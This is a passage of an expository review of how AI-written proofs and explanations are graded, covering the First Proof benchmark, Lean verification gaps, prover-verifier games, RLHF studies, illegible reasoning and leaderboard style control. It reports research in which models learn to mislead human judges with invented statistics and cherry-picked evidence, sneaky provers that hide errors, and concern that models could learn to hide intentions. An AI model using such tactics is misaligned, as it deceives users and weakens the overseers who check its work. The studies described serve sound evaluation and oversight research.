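which is above zero only if $p$ is more than one half. If wrong answers scored zero, as they do on most benchmarks, a system would never lose by guessing. With human referees, somebody also has to read every guess. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the main findings of the June round.

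| System | Models it used | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with other OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | itself, with one prompt per problem | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. Each problem it declined was solved by at least one other system, but Siege might not have gained by trying them, since its solutions could have been wrong. Humanize, which runs on an open-weight model, made major errors in every solution it submitted.

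The leading systems did less well on the other two marks, exposition and citations. First Proof (2026) reports that a third of ProofCouncil's responses had a negative average mark for exposition, and describes the systems' exposition as "generally weak". The referees judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's.

About a third of ProofCouncil's ten responses got a negative mark for exposition, but only one fell short on correctness, so at least two correct proofs were marked down for exposition. Astra solved seven problems but cited adequately in only four, so at least three of its correct proofs had inadequate citations. ProofCouncil had at least two correct proofs with inadequate citations. Under the June rules, each of these proofs would still have counted as a pass.

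ProofCouncil uses GPT-6 Astra, so comparing the two gives some idea of what a harness adds. The harness raised the number of correct solutions from seven to nine and the number with adequate citations from four to seven. It also raised the cost of the ten problems from $36 to $1,888, or about $926 for each extra correct proof. Adequate citations apparently depend partly on how much a system searches for them. A harness can also make results worse, since MerLean uses Astra too and solved only four problems.

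### How much can ten problems show?

ProofCouncil's lead over Astra, nine problems to seven, is weak evidence that it is the better system. The problem-level scores from Jiang and colleagues show that ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra missed, and Astra solved one that ProofCouncil missed. If the two were equally good and each of these four problems were a coin toss, a split of three to one or wider would occur in 10 of 16 cases. The evidence that ProofCouncil is better than Humanize is stronger. ProofCouncil solved all nine problems on which those two differed, and coin tosses would give such a one-sided result about once in 256 tries.

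The exposition figure is just as imprecise. If the problems were a random sample, three bad scores out of ten would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. But the sample wasn't random. First Proof chose problems that a human had already solved in a few pages, so a score of nine out of ten is weak evidence of the share of all research questions that a system could answer. One example is enough to show that a real research proof can be correct but badly written, and there were at least two in October. But ten problems are far too few to estimate how closely the two marks are correlated.

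Comparing rounds is even harder. First Proof says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in June, but the October problems were new and their human proofs could be 50% longer. ProofCouncil's June total is also uncertain, because a technical fault lost its answer to one problem. Jiang and colleagues count six passes, First Proof's comparison implies seven, and Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported "six or seven". Citations seem to be improving, although some problems have more earlier work to cite than others. In June the referees flagged missing or wrong references in eight of the ten solutions by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and in October they found the citations inadequate in six of Astra's ten.

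Referees can also disagree. In June, one solution to a topology problem received three different recommendations: minor revisions for its citations, minor revisions for its mathematics, and major revisions. Experts can usually settle whether a lemma is false by finding a counterexample, as they did with the probability problem. They have no such procedure for deciding whether a proof is pedantic, so an average of two or three exposition marks probably depends more on which referees gave them than a correctness mark does. First Proof publishes the referee reports along with the solutions, so other mathematicians can at least see why a solution got a low mark.

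### Measuring the proofs themselves

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on the referee's taste by counting features of the text. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models re-prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*. The *Elements* suits this because every proof may use only definitions, basic assumptions and earlier propositions, and Thomas Heath's English edition records which ones Euclid's proofs rely on. For each proposition, a model received the statement and a list of everything it was allowed to cite. Claude Opus 4.6 went through the whole work three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each.

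Li and colleagues measured how far two proofs draw on the same material with the Jaccard similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of items that the two proofs cite, it is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If two proofs cite four items each and have two in common, they cite six different items in all, so their similarity is 2/6, or about 0.33. On average, the AI runs had a similarity of about 0.68 with one another and about 0.37 with the human proofs.

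The AI proofs relied on first principles more often than the human proofs did. About 40% of the citations in the Opus proofs were to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% in the human text. Proposition 18 of Book V, which states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d, is an extreme case. The human proof argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems, while the AI proof starts from the definition of proportion, and the two proofs share no citations. The AI proofs were also longer. The human proofs averaged 314 words, compared with 375 for GPT-6 Astra, 568 for Opus and 702 for Fable.

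Li and colleagues conclude that AI has a proving style of its own, but the comparison has some weak points. The 0.68 comes from three runs of the same model, which would be expected to resemble one another. The gap ran in the same direction across models, but its size may depend on the model, since Astra took a different route from Euclid's on 161 propositions and Fable on only 34. Part of the gap may also reflect how the proofs cite their assumptions, because Heath often leaves basic ones unmentioned and the models had to list everything they used. In about 68% of the Opus proofs, the argument followed Euclid's path and differed only in how finely it cited the steps. The comparison also used only one human text, so we can't tell whether 0.37 is low for two people who prove the same theorem independently.

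Aryal (2026) studied proofs written in Lean instead of English. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and compared them with mathlib, the main Lean library, which human contributors write and review. One of the measures concerns reuse. If an argument needs the same fact four times, the author can prove it once, give it a name and refer to it, or can write the proof out four times. Suppose that the proof of a fact takes $s$ steps and the argument uses it $u$ times. By Aryal's rule, naming the fact saves space if

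$$(u-1)\,s>u+1.$$

If the argument uses a ten-step fact twice, the left side is 10 and the right side is 3, so the fact is worth naming. A fact used only once is never worth naming, because the left side is zero.

Aryal then found that OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the saving available from reuse, compared with 73% for mathlib's. Lean's automated procedures, which fill in routine steps, also affect a proof's size. Among proofs that called none of them, the figures were 55% and 86%. In addition, 40% of OpenAI's proofs would have been smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of mathlib's.

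Mathlib is a demanding standard because reviewers shorten and polish its proofs before accepting them, so Aryal also looked at Lean code that people had written for particular research projects. This code was about as long as OpenAI's and left as many assumptions unused. The only difference that still stood out was that OpenAI's code made more intermediate claims. Setting the automated steps aside also removed most of the difference in length that had made AI proofs seem much longer than mathlib's at first.

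Neither study measured whether anybody understood the proofs. Li and colleagues expect that long chains back to first principles make a text harder to read. That is plausible for a mathematician who knows the later theorems well, but a student who has just learned the definition of proportion might prefer the AI proof of Proposition 18. Compression is an even more doubtful guide to clarity. In mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims are used only once, so they make a proof slightly longer, but they break it into stages that a reader can follow. Counting citations and steps gives the same result every time, while referees may differ, but readers are still needed to judge whether a higher count is a fault.

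### What a machine-checked proof vouches for

Lean checks every step of a proof, so it could settle the correctness mark and leave exposition to the referees, but only if someone first confirms that the formal proof and the written text are about the same thing.

One possible mismatch is in the statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, "only checks proofs, not statements". If a translator leaves out a condition or picks the wrong definition, the kernel will accept a correct proof of a different theorem. Even careful people often make such mistakes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how a team translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into Lean by hand and reviewed the results. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For seven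 other theorems, the audits found that the original papers had left out a (mostly trivial) assumption without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 corrections of this sort by October 2026.

The question became pressing that month, when OpenAI released a mass of papers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. Four days after the release, it said that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking a statement is far less work than checking a 100-page proof, but a person who knows the subject has to do it.

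The other mismatch is between the formal proof and the prose one, and it can remain even when the formal statement is right. Suppose that a model printed the false answer about dots, in which any odd number of new dots makes the next square, beside a Lean proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The Lean proof could use a different, valid argument, such as induction, which shows that the formula holds for 1 and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The kernel would accept this proof because it is valid, and would not check the prose. A pupil who saw the certificate would then have good reason to believe the false rule about dots.

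*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that a true-or-false verdict from Lean can be useful in itself, but that the prose proof could still be wrong unless the formal proof translates it faithfully. Incorrect prose would then mislead both human readers and the future AI models that learn from it. According to the paper, no AI system can yet guarantee a faithful translation, and this is a major open problem. Readers can't get around it by studying the code, since hardly anyone will read millions of lines of Lean to find an idea.

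*From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* presents a more hopeful view of the division of labour. Once a person has confirmed the statement, the effort saved on checking each line can go into judging whether the result matters and whether the proof offers any insight. First Proof's referees would save less effort because they mark a written solution. A Lean certificate could assure them that the theorem is true, but they would still have to read the written argument to check that it proves the theorem and to mark the exposition.

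## How does training for correct answers or for approval change explanations?

First Proof's referees found correct proofs with poor exposition, but the cause is hard to identify in a finished commercial system because so many things went into its training. Researchers can learn more by training a model on one kind of reward and seeing how its explanations change. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school word problems. They took a model from the GPT-4 family, lightly trained on human-written mathematics, and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose sharply. Its solutions also grew longer, as it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, although they still ended in the right number.

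The team then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would score about 50%. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. Length may explain part of this, since 45 seconds is enough to check four lines of arithmetic but not the same problem solved three ways. The model's solutions had lost legibility, which is how easily a reader or a weaker model can follow and check a piece of reasoning.

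### A game with three roles

Kirchner and colleagues next changed the reward so that solutions also had to be easy to check. The idea comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions it before accepting. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the verifier in the classical theory is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. In OpenAI's version, the verifier is a small language model that is trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power and has to learn to recognize a correct solution.

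The large model plays either the helpful prover or the sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. Both have to write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be incorrect.

Each round of training has two phases. First, the verifier studies solutions whose correctness is known and learns to score the right ones above the wrong ones. Then the prover trains against that verifier. It writes a batch of attempts at each problem, and $V'$ is the amount by which the verifier's score for an attempt exceeds the batch average. The reward for an attempt is

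$$R=\begin{cases}+V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer suits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer does not suit the role}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where a right answer suits the helpful role and a wrong answer suits the sneaky one. In the next round both models start afresh, but the verifier's training data now include the provers' latest solutions, so old tricks stop working.

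In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, a sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then calculated 5 × 9 as 36. By the third round, a sneaky solution had multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in that solution is right, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the solution against the question.

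The sneaky role seems to matter. When the team dropped the roles and rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier, contractors' accuracy did not improve significantly over the rounds, though this was a pilot study with design flaws. A stricter reward, which counted the verifier's score only if the answer suited the role, also worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed such different styles that the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. The verifier's size also mattered. Training with a verifier ten times smaller produced weak provers that wrote badly, while training with one as large as the prover produced accurate solutions that were hard to read.

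### The price of being easy to check

By the end of the game, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, and the helpful prover solved considerably more problems. But it achieved only about half of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at about 60% and 80%. The gap is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is also trained to be easy to check:

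$$\text{legibility tax}=A_{\text{correct only}}-A_{\text{correct and checkable}}\approx 80-60=20 \text{ points.}$$

This figure comes from one set of easy problems with known answers, and it depends on when training stops. An earlier version of the correctness-only model was less accurate but more readable, so stopping early might have produced some of the same legibility without any game. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this but say they know of no principled way to choose when to stop.

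Legibility in this experiment means that a person in a hurry can tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, which is narrower than communicative quality. The starting model worked out the age of Shawna's father in two sentences. After five rounds of the game, the model wrote that it would calculate Aliya's age, then that the problem gives it as 3, and it introduced each of the other two steps before carrying it out. This may help someone with 45 seconds, but First Proof's referees, who had more time and knew the subject, found similar detail pedantic.

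### One model solves and another explains

In the OpenAI experiment, the model worked out its answer in the same text that the verifier judged. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that using one text for both purposes might be causing the tax, and that a second model could rewrite the first one's reasoning to make it readable. Kim and Lee tried this with a solver that they trained only for correct final answers and then left unchanged. A translator rewrote the solver's solution $s$ as $\tau(s)$. A sneaky translator received both $s$ and the correct answer $y$, so that it could avoid that answer, and wrote a solution $\tau'(s,y)$ with a wrong one.

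The verifier gives each text a score $v$ between 0 and 1. Its training objective is to predict whether the text's answer is correct:

$$R_V=-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(v(\tau),\text{correct}(\tau)\big)+\ell\big(v(\tau'),\text{correct}(\tau')\big)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for wrong predictions. The translators' objective is

$$R_T=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[r\big(v(\tau),\text{same answer as }s\big)+r\big(v(\tau'),\text{wrong answer}\big)\right].$$

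Here, text that meets its condition always gets a higher reward than text that doesn't, and among texts that meet it, more convincing ones get higher rewards. The ordinary translator must now keep the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong. Kim and Lee call this being faithful. Their condition covers only the final answer, so a translation could still reach that answer by steps the solver never took.

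The experiment used 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K. Half were for training the verifier and half for training the solver and translators. The solver wrote 16 solutions to each problem. The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and the verifier from the even smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee measured accuracy on 1,024 other problems.

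| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator lowered accuracy by about one problem out of 1,024, while the ordinary game lowered it by almost 35 points. The comparison probably overstates the ordinary game's loss, because its prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee name as another possible cause of the loss. The translator's small loss is also unsurprising, because it was rewarded for copying an answer. It matters more whether the translator's text is easier to check, and the evidence for that is thin. The translations became shorter and better structured, and the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee did not test any human readers.

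Still, the design suggests a way to score solving and explaining separately. An evaluator could give several models the same set of solutions to explain, then measure how well readers judge each version. Since the solutions are the same, any difference would come from the explanations.

The set should include wrong solutions. Kim and Lee's solver gets 43% of the test problems wrong, and under the objective above the translator gets the most reward by making those answers convincing too. They acknowledge in their proof that the ordinary and the sneaky translator are doing the same job in such cases. The reward they used in practice only partly fixes this, because it deducts up to about 1.7 points from a translation of a wrong answer that is more convincing than average, but a flat 2 points from one that is less convincing than average. A good explainer would make the solver's mistake easy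 to find, so an evaluator should count how often readers reject wrong solutions as well as how often they accept right ones.

### When approval is the reward

Developers also train models for human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the raters can't tell whether an answer is right, a persuasive argument for a wrong answer may score as high as a sound argument.

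Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Its reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare responses. In the second, a model wrote Python programs. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this substitute because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

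Thirty-five freelancers then judged the answers, with three minutes and the passage in front of them. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes and the freedom to run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the judges did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Approval rose by between 6 and 14 points, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose much more:

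| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs, reward from the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

People spent at least as long on the outputs from after RLHF, so laziness does not explain their errors. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, it defended the same option throughout, using invented statistics or carefully selected parts of the passage. Wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic after RLHF, so the students gave up reading them and relied on tests. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

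The programming result shows what can happen when outcome grading uses too few tests. It is not really about approval, since no person's opinion entered the reward. Wen and colleagues also trained models on full correctness and tested them on 160 of the questions. People accepted these models' errors far less often than after the other training. But in the question task, the models' arguments were generally unconvincing, and people tended to answer that they were unsure. That is the right response to a bad argument for a wrong answer, but it also means people don't accept right answers that are badly argued.

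Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the question task's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that it cut the passages, typically about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) long, to fewer than 500. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received no passage. Neither it nor the model being trained had much chance of learning which answers were right, so training could reward little besides answers that sounded right.

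Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the cuts can't be the whole explanation. They also found that the code had truncated about a third of the programming problems, but they did not rerun that task.

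The new experiment covered one of the three settings and involved no human judges, so nobody knows whether people would catch the errors that remain at 72% accuracy. The human study by Wen and colleagues is good evidence that a model can learn to write more convincingly without becoming more correct, and that people given a few minutes will then miss more of its mistakes. The study does not reliably show how large this effect is in ordinary RLHF. A developer who lets both the model and the reward model read the passage should expect an effect smaller than 24 points, and perhaps none.

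### Reasoning that nobody was meant to read

Reasoning models write at length before they give an answer. Training usually rewards the answer and ignores the text before it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way, and its responses mixed English and Chinese. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reports that a 2025 paper by Jose found stretches of apparent nonsense in the middle of some leading models' otherwise sensible reasoning. Removing these stretches made the models perform considerably worse, which suggests that the models were using them.

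It is less clear how often this happens. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a second run of Jose's code on DeepSeek-R1, using the same graduate-level science questions but a different company to host the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original run. Some of the nonsense may have come from the way the original host ran the model, so studies of illegible reasoning should test a model on more than one host.

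Sullivan and Koller give a reason to expect some drift anyway. A model trained on written-out solutions has to imitate every word, while a model trained on final answers can write anything beforehand as long as the answer is right. They prove that the first kind of training limits how far a model's writing can move from human language, and that the second sets no such limit. They also trained three small models on GSM8K in both ways and had other small models predict each answer from part of the working, without seeing the question. For two of the three, the working was harder to follow after training on final answers. The third, Qwen, could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, and its working was equally easy to follow either way. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning to do something new.

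They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach, which sounds like a legibility tax that no method can avoid. But their measure of drift compares the model with people on the reasoning and the answer together. Suppose that people write 36 for 5 × 9 one time in a hundred and otherwise write 45, while a model writes 36 with probability $\varepsilon$. On this question the model's drift is at least

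$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{\varepsilon}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{1-\varepsilon},$$

which grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. By this measure, a model that wrote perfect English and never made the slip would have drifted infinitely far from human language. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can lie entirely in the answers. They reply that if people can't solve a problem, a model that reasons like a person and still gets it right must be using the words in a new sense. This may be true at the frontier of research, but it doesn't show that a model has to be obscure about problems that people can solve and explain.

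Measurements of larger models do not show a fixed trade-off either. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) collected 84,396 pieces of working text from 12 models, gave two weak models longer and longer portions of each, and recorded how often the weak models then reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to be slightly less helpful to the weak models (correlation −0.39), and the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh of the 12 for helpfulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were also among the four most accurate, ranked first and third. DeepSeek-R1 had looked very illegible in Jose's test.

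A model writes working text to reach an answer, not to inform a reader, so marking it for clarity, emphasis and fit to the reader makes little sense. Using those marks as a training reward could also do harm. Sullivan and Koller report that DeepSeek's reward for consistent language made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training pressure on working text might teach a model to hide its intentions.

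A better test of a model's working is whether an overseer can use it to catch mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues asked a weak model to pick out the wrong solutions to mathematics problems and measured its F1 score, which is 1 if it flags every wrong solution and no right ones. The weak model scored 0.85 with DeepSeek-R1's working and 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B's. DeepSeek-R1's working would be a poor explanation for a student, because it is long, repeats itself and often changes direction, but it was more useful for catching errors.

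An explanation addressed to a person should be judged by what that person can do with it, however the model reached its answer. In practice, such explanations can be hard to separate from a model's private notes, because some of the shorthand turns up in messages to users. Programmers have nicknamed the compressed English of coding agents "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, built a translator to make it readable, according to the university's *Q and A with the Experts*. Sullivan and Koller quote an example in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" becomes "Only owners can merge." The first version does no harm in an agent's private notes, but in a message to a shop owner it would deserve a lower mark for exposition, even though it is accurate.

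## Do graders mistake good style for correct content?

People find it hard to judge a message's accuracy separately from its exposition. Their impression of one quality tends to influence their rating of another, which is called the halo effect. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on qualities such as physique, intelligence and leadership agreed more closely than the qualities themselves plausibly could.

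Suppose that solutions vary in correctness $c$ and in quality of exposition $e$, and that the two are independent and vary equally. Graders mark exposition accurately, but they also let a share $h$ of it slip into the correctness mark, so the two marks are

$$C=c+he,\qquad E=e,\qquad \operatorname{corr}(C,E)=\frac{h}{\sqrt{1+h^2}}.$$

If $h$ is 0.5, the marks for style and correctness have a correlation of about 0.45, even though the qualities themselves are unrelated. Faults that affect both marks, such as writing "clearly" in place of a proof, also make them correlate. Graders can label those faults but not a halo effect, because they don't know that it has affected them. The halo effect would also distort comparisons between models, since improving only a model's prose would raise its correctness mark.

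### Confident errors and short truths

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked for such effects among crowdworkers recruited online to rate AI responses. The crowdworkers checked summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Some responses were decoys that the model had written for a different request. Being irrelevant to the request does not make a decoy more likely to contain factual errors or contradictions, but the crowdworkers reported more of both in the decoys. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers decided early on that a decoy was bad, and that this opinion influenced their other marks.

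In a second experiment, the models received hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. The researchers themselves also checked a sample of the responses to estimate how many actually contained factual errors.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
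| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the group of responses that had the most. Complex language had no comparable effect, since they reported about as many errors in responses that used it as in responses written in simple language.

The instructions changed the content of the responses as well as the wording, so this was not a clean test of wording. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers also knew what they hoped to find when they checked the responses themselves. But the crowdworkers' figures and the researchers' moved in opposite directions, while the difference in content should have moved both in the same direction.

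In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in 12 versions, deliberately varying the length, factual errors and quality of English. They corrected the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Judges then compared the versions in pairs. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings, in which a higher number means more wins.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
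|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| No factual errors but bad grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

The crowd rated long answers with major errors, such as advice to treat stress with ten cups of coffee a day, above short correct ones. The experts, 20 people with at least a master's degree, rated the short correct answers higher, though they judged only 200 pairs. Both AI judges rated fluent answers with major errors above correct answers with bad grammar.

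Still, the judges were choosing the better answer overall, and a reader may reasonably prefer 100 words with one or two slips to 50 words without any. The results for accuracy alone are more worrying. The crowd gave 963 points to short correct answers and 955 to short answers with major errors. Both kinds of answer were short and fluent, so style can't explain why the crowd failed to tell them apart. People probably didn't check the facts, and graders who don't check have little besides style to judge by.

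Later evidence about people is consistent with this but does not settle the cause. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes students who received AI feedback on their solutions to physics problems. On a five-point scale, students rated the correctness of correct feedback at 4.3 on average and of incorrect feedback at 4.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only two students mentioned errors in their written comments. The comparison included just nine incorrect cases. The researchers also did not vary the style, so the students may have missed the errors because they knew too little physics. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more wrong answers after training had made the arguments more persuasive.

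### How leaderboards adjust for style

Nobody supervises the graders on public preference leaderboards. A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, gets responses from two anonymous models and votes for one. The French government runs a similar site. The paper describing its data, *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some voters may not read both responses carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting.

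To turn votes into a ranking, such sites use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model $i$ a strength $\beta_i$. The probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}.$$

A program finds the strengths that best predict all the votes. The leaderboard then converts them to a larger scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

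Style control is a statistical adjustment that removes the effect of length and formatting from these ratings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that started Chatbot Arena, introduced it there. A program first counts the tokens, headers, lists and pieces of bold text in each response. For each feature, it then divides the difference between the two responses by their sum. Responses of 500 and 520 tokens are therefore almost equal (a difference of 0.02), while responses of 20 and 40 tokens are far apart (0.33), although the gap is 20 tokens both times. After rescaling, these differences $z_f$ enter the formula along with the strengths:

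$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_f\gamma_f z_f)}}.$$

The program now estimates the strengths $\beta$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ together. A large $\gamma_f$ means that voters tend to choose the response with more of feature $f$. The leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$ alone, so it predicts which model would win if both responses had the same length and formatting. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text.

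Suppose that model A beats model B in 55% of their battles, and that A's response is always longer by one unit on the rescaled measure. Without style control, the difference in strength is $\ln(55/45)\approx 0.201$, a lead of 35 rating points for A. With the length coefficient from Chatbot Arena, it becomes

$$\beta_A-\beta_B=0.201-0.249=-0.048.$$

A is now 8 points behind, and the formula predicts it would win only 49% of battles at equal length. The coefficient of 0.249 has to be estimated from other battles, because if A always writes more than B, battles between the two can't show whether voters like A's content or its length.

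When LMSYS applied the adjustment to the real leaderboard, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, later tried adding emoji and tone to the adjustment. According to Arena's *Sentiment Control*, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting for these features lowered the rankings of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised that of Claude 3.7.

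The same method can adjust for biases that have nothing to do with writing. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also adjusts for how long a response takes to load. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 Arena added a term for each of two biases, after it had begun turning some ordinary chats into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the response on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat.

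### When length is a merit

A longer response may win because it is better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where writing out the steps makes a response longer and can also improve it. In the note about the instalment bug, Agent A includes a sentence about the refunds it did not test. If voters preferred the note because of that sentence, style control would attribute part of the win to length. It would deduct just as much from a note padded to the same length.

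The style adjustment therefore does not produce separate scores for content and communication. Headings and lists can help a reader find an important warning, so they are part of communicative quality, but the adjustment removes their average effect from the rating. The style coefficients don't measure communication either, because they reflect what voters prefer, including padding and needless bold text. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) caution in *What Wins a Vote?* that a model's adjusted strength is the preference that remains after accounting for the measured features, not pure skill.

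Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. When they considered bold text alone, a typical increase (one standard deviation) went with 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when the analysis also included the other formatting features, and to 11% once it included length and language as well. Because these features usually appear together, it is hard to tell from the votes how much each one contributed to a win. Greater variety of vocabulary, measured in a way that hardly depends on length, went with 17% higher odds. It is unclear whether this reflects style or substance, since a writer with more to say probably uses a wider range of words.

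The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The researchers compared the original and adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one measures capability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusted an AI judge's preferences to predict what they would be if both responses had the same length. This raised the correlation between its ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena's ranking comes from votes, which themselves favour longer responses, so the higher correlation shows that the adjusted judge agrees better with voters, but not that it is better at recognising correct answers.

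An adjustment that works for one kind of task may also be wrong for another. In August 2025, Arena went back to the plain Bradley-Terry model for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

### What AI judges prefer

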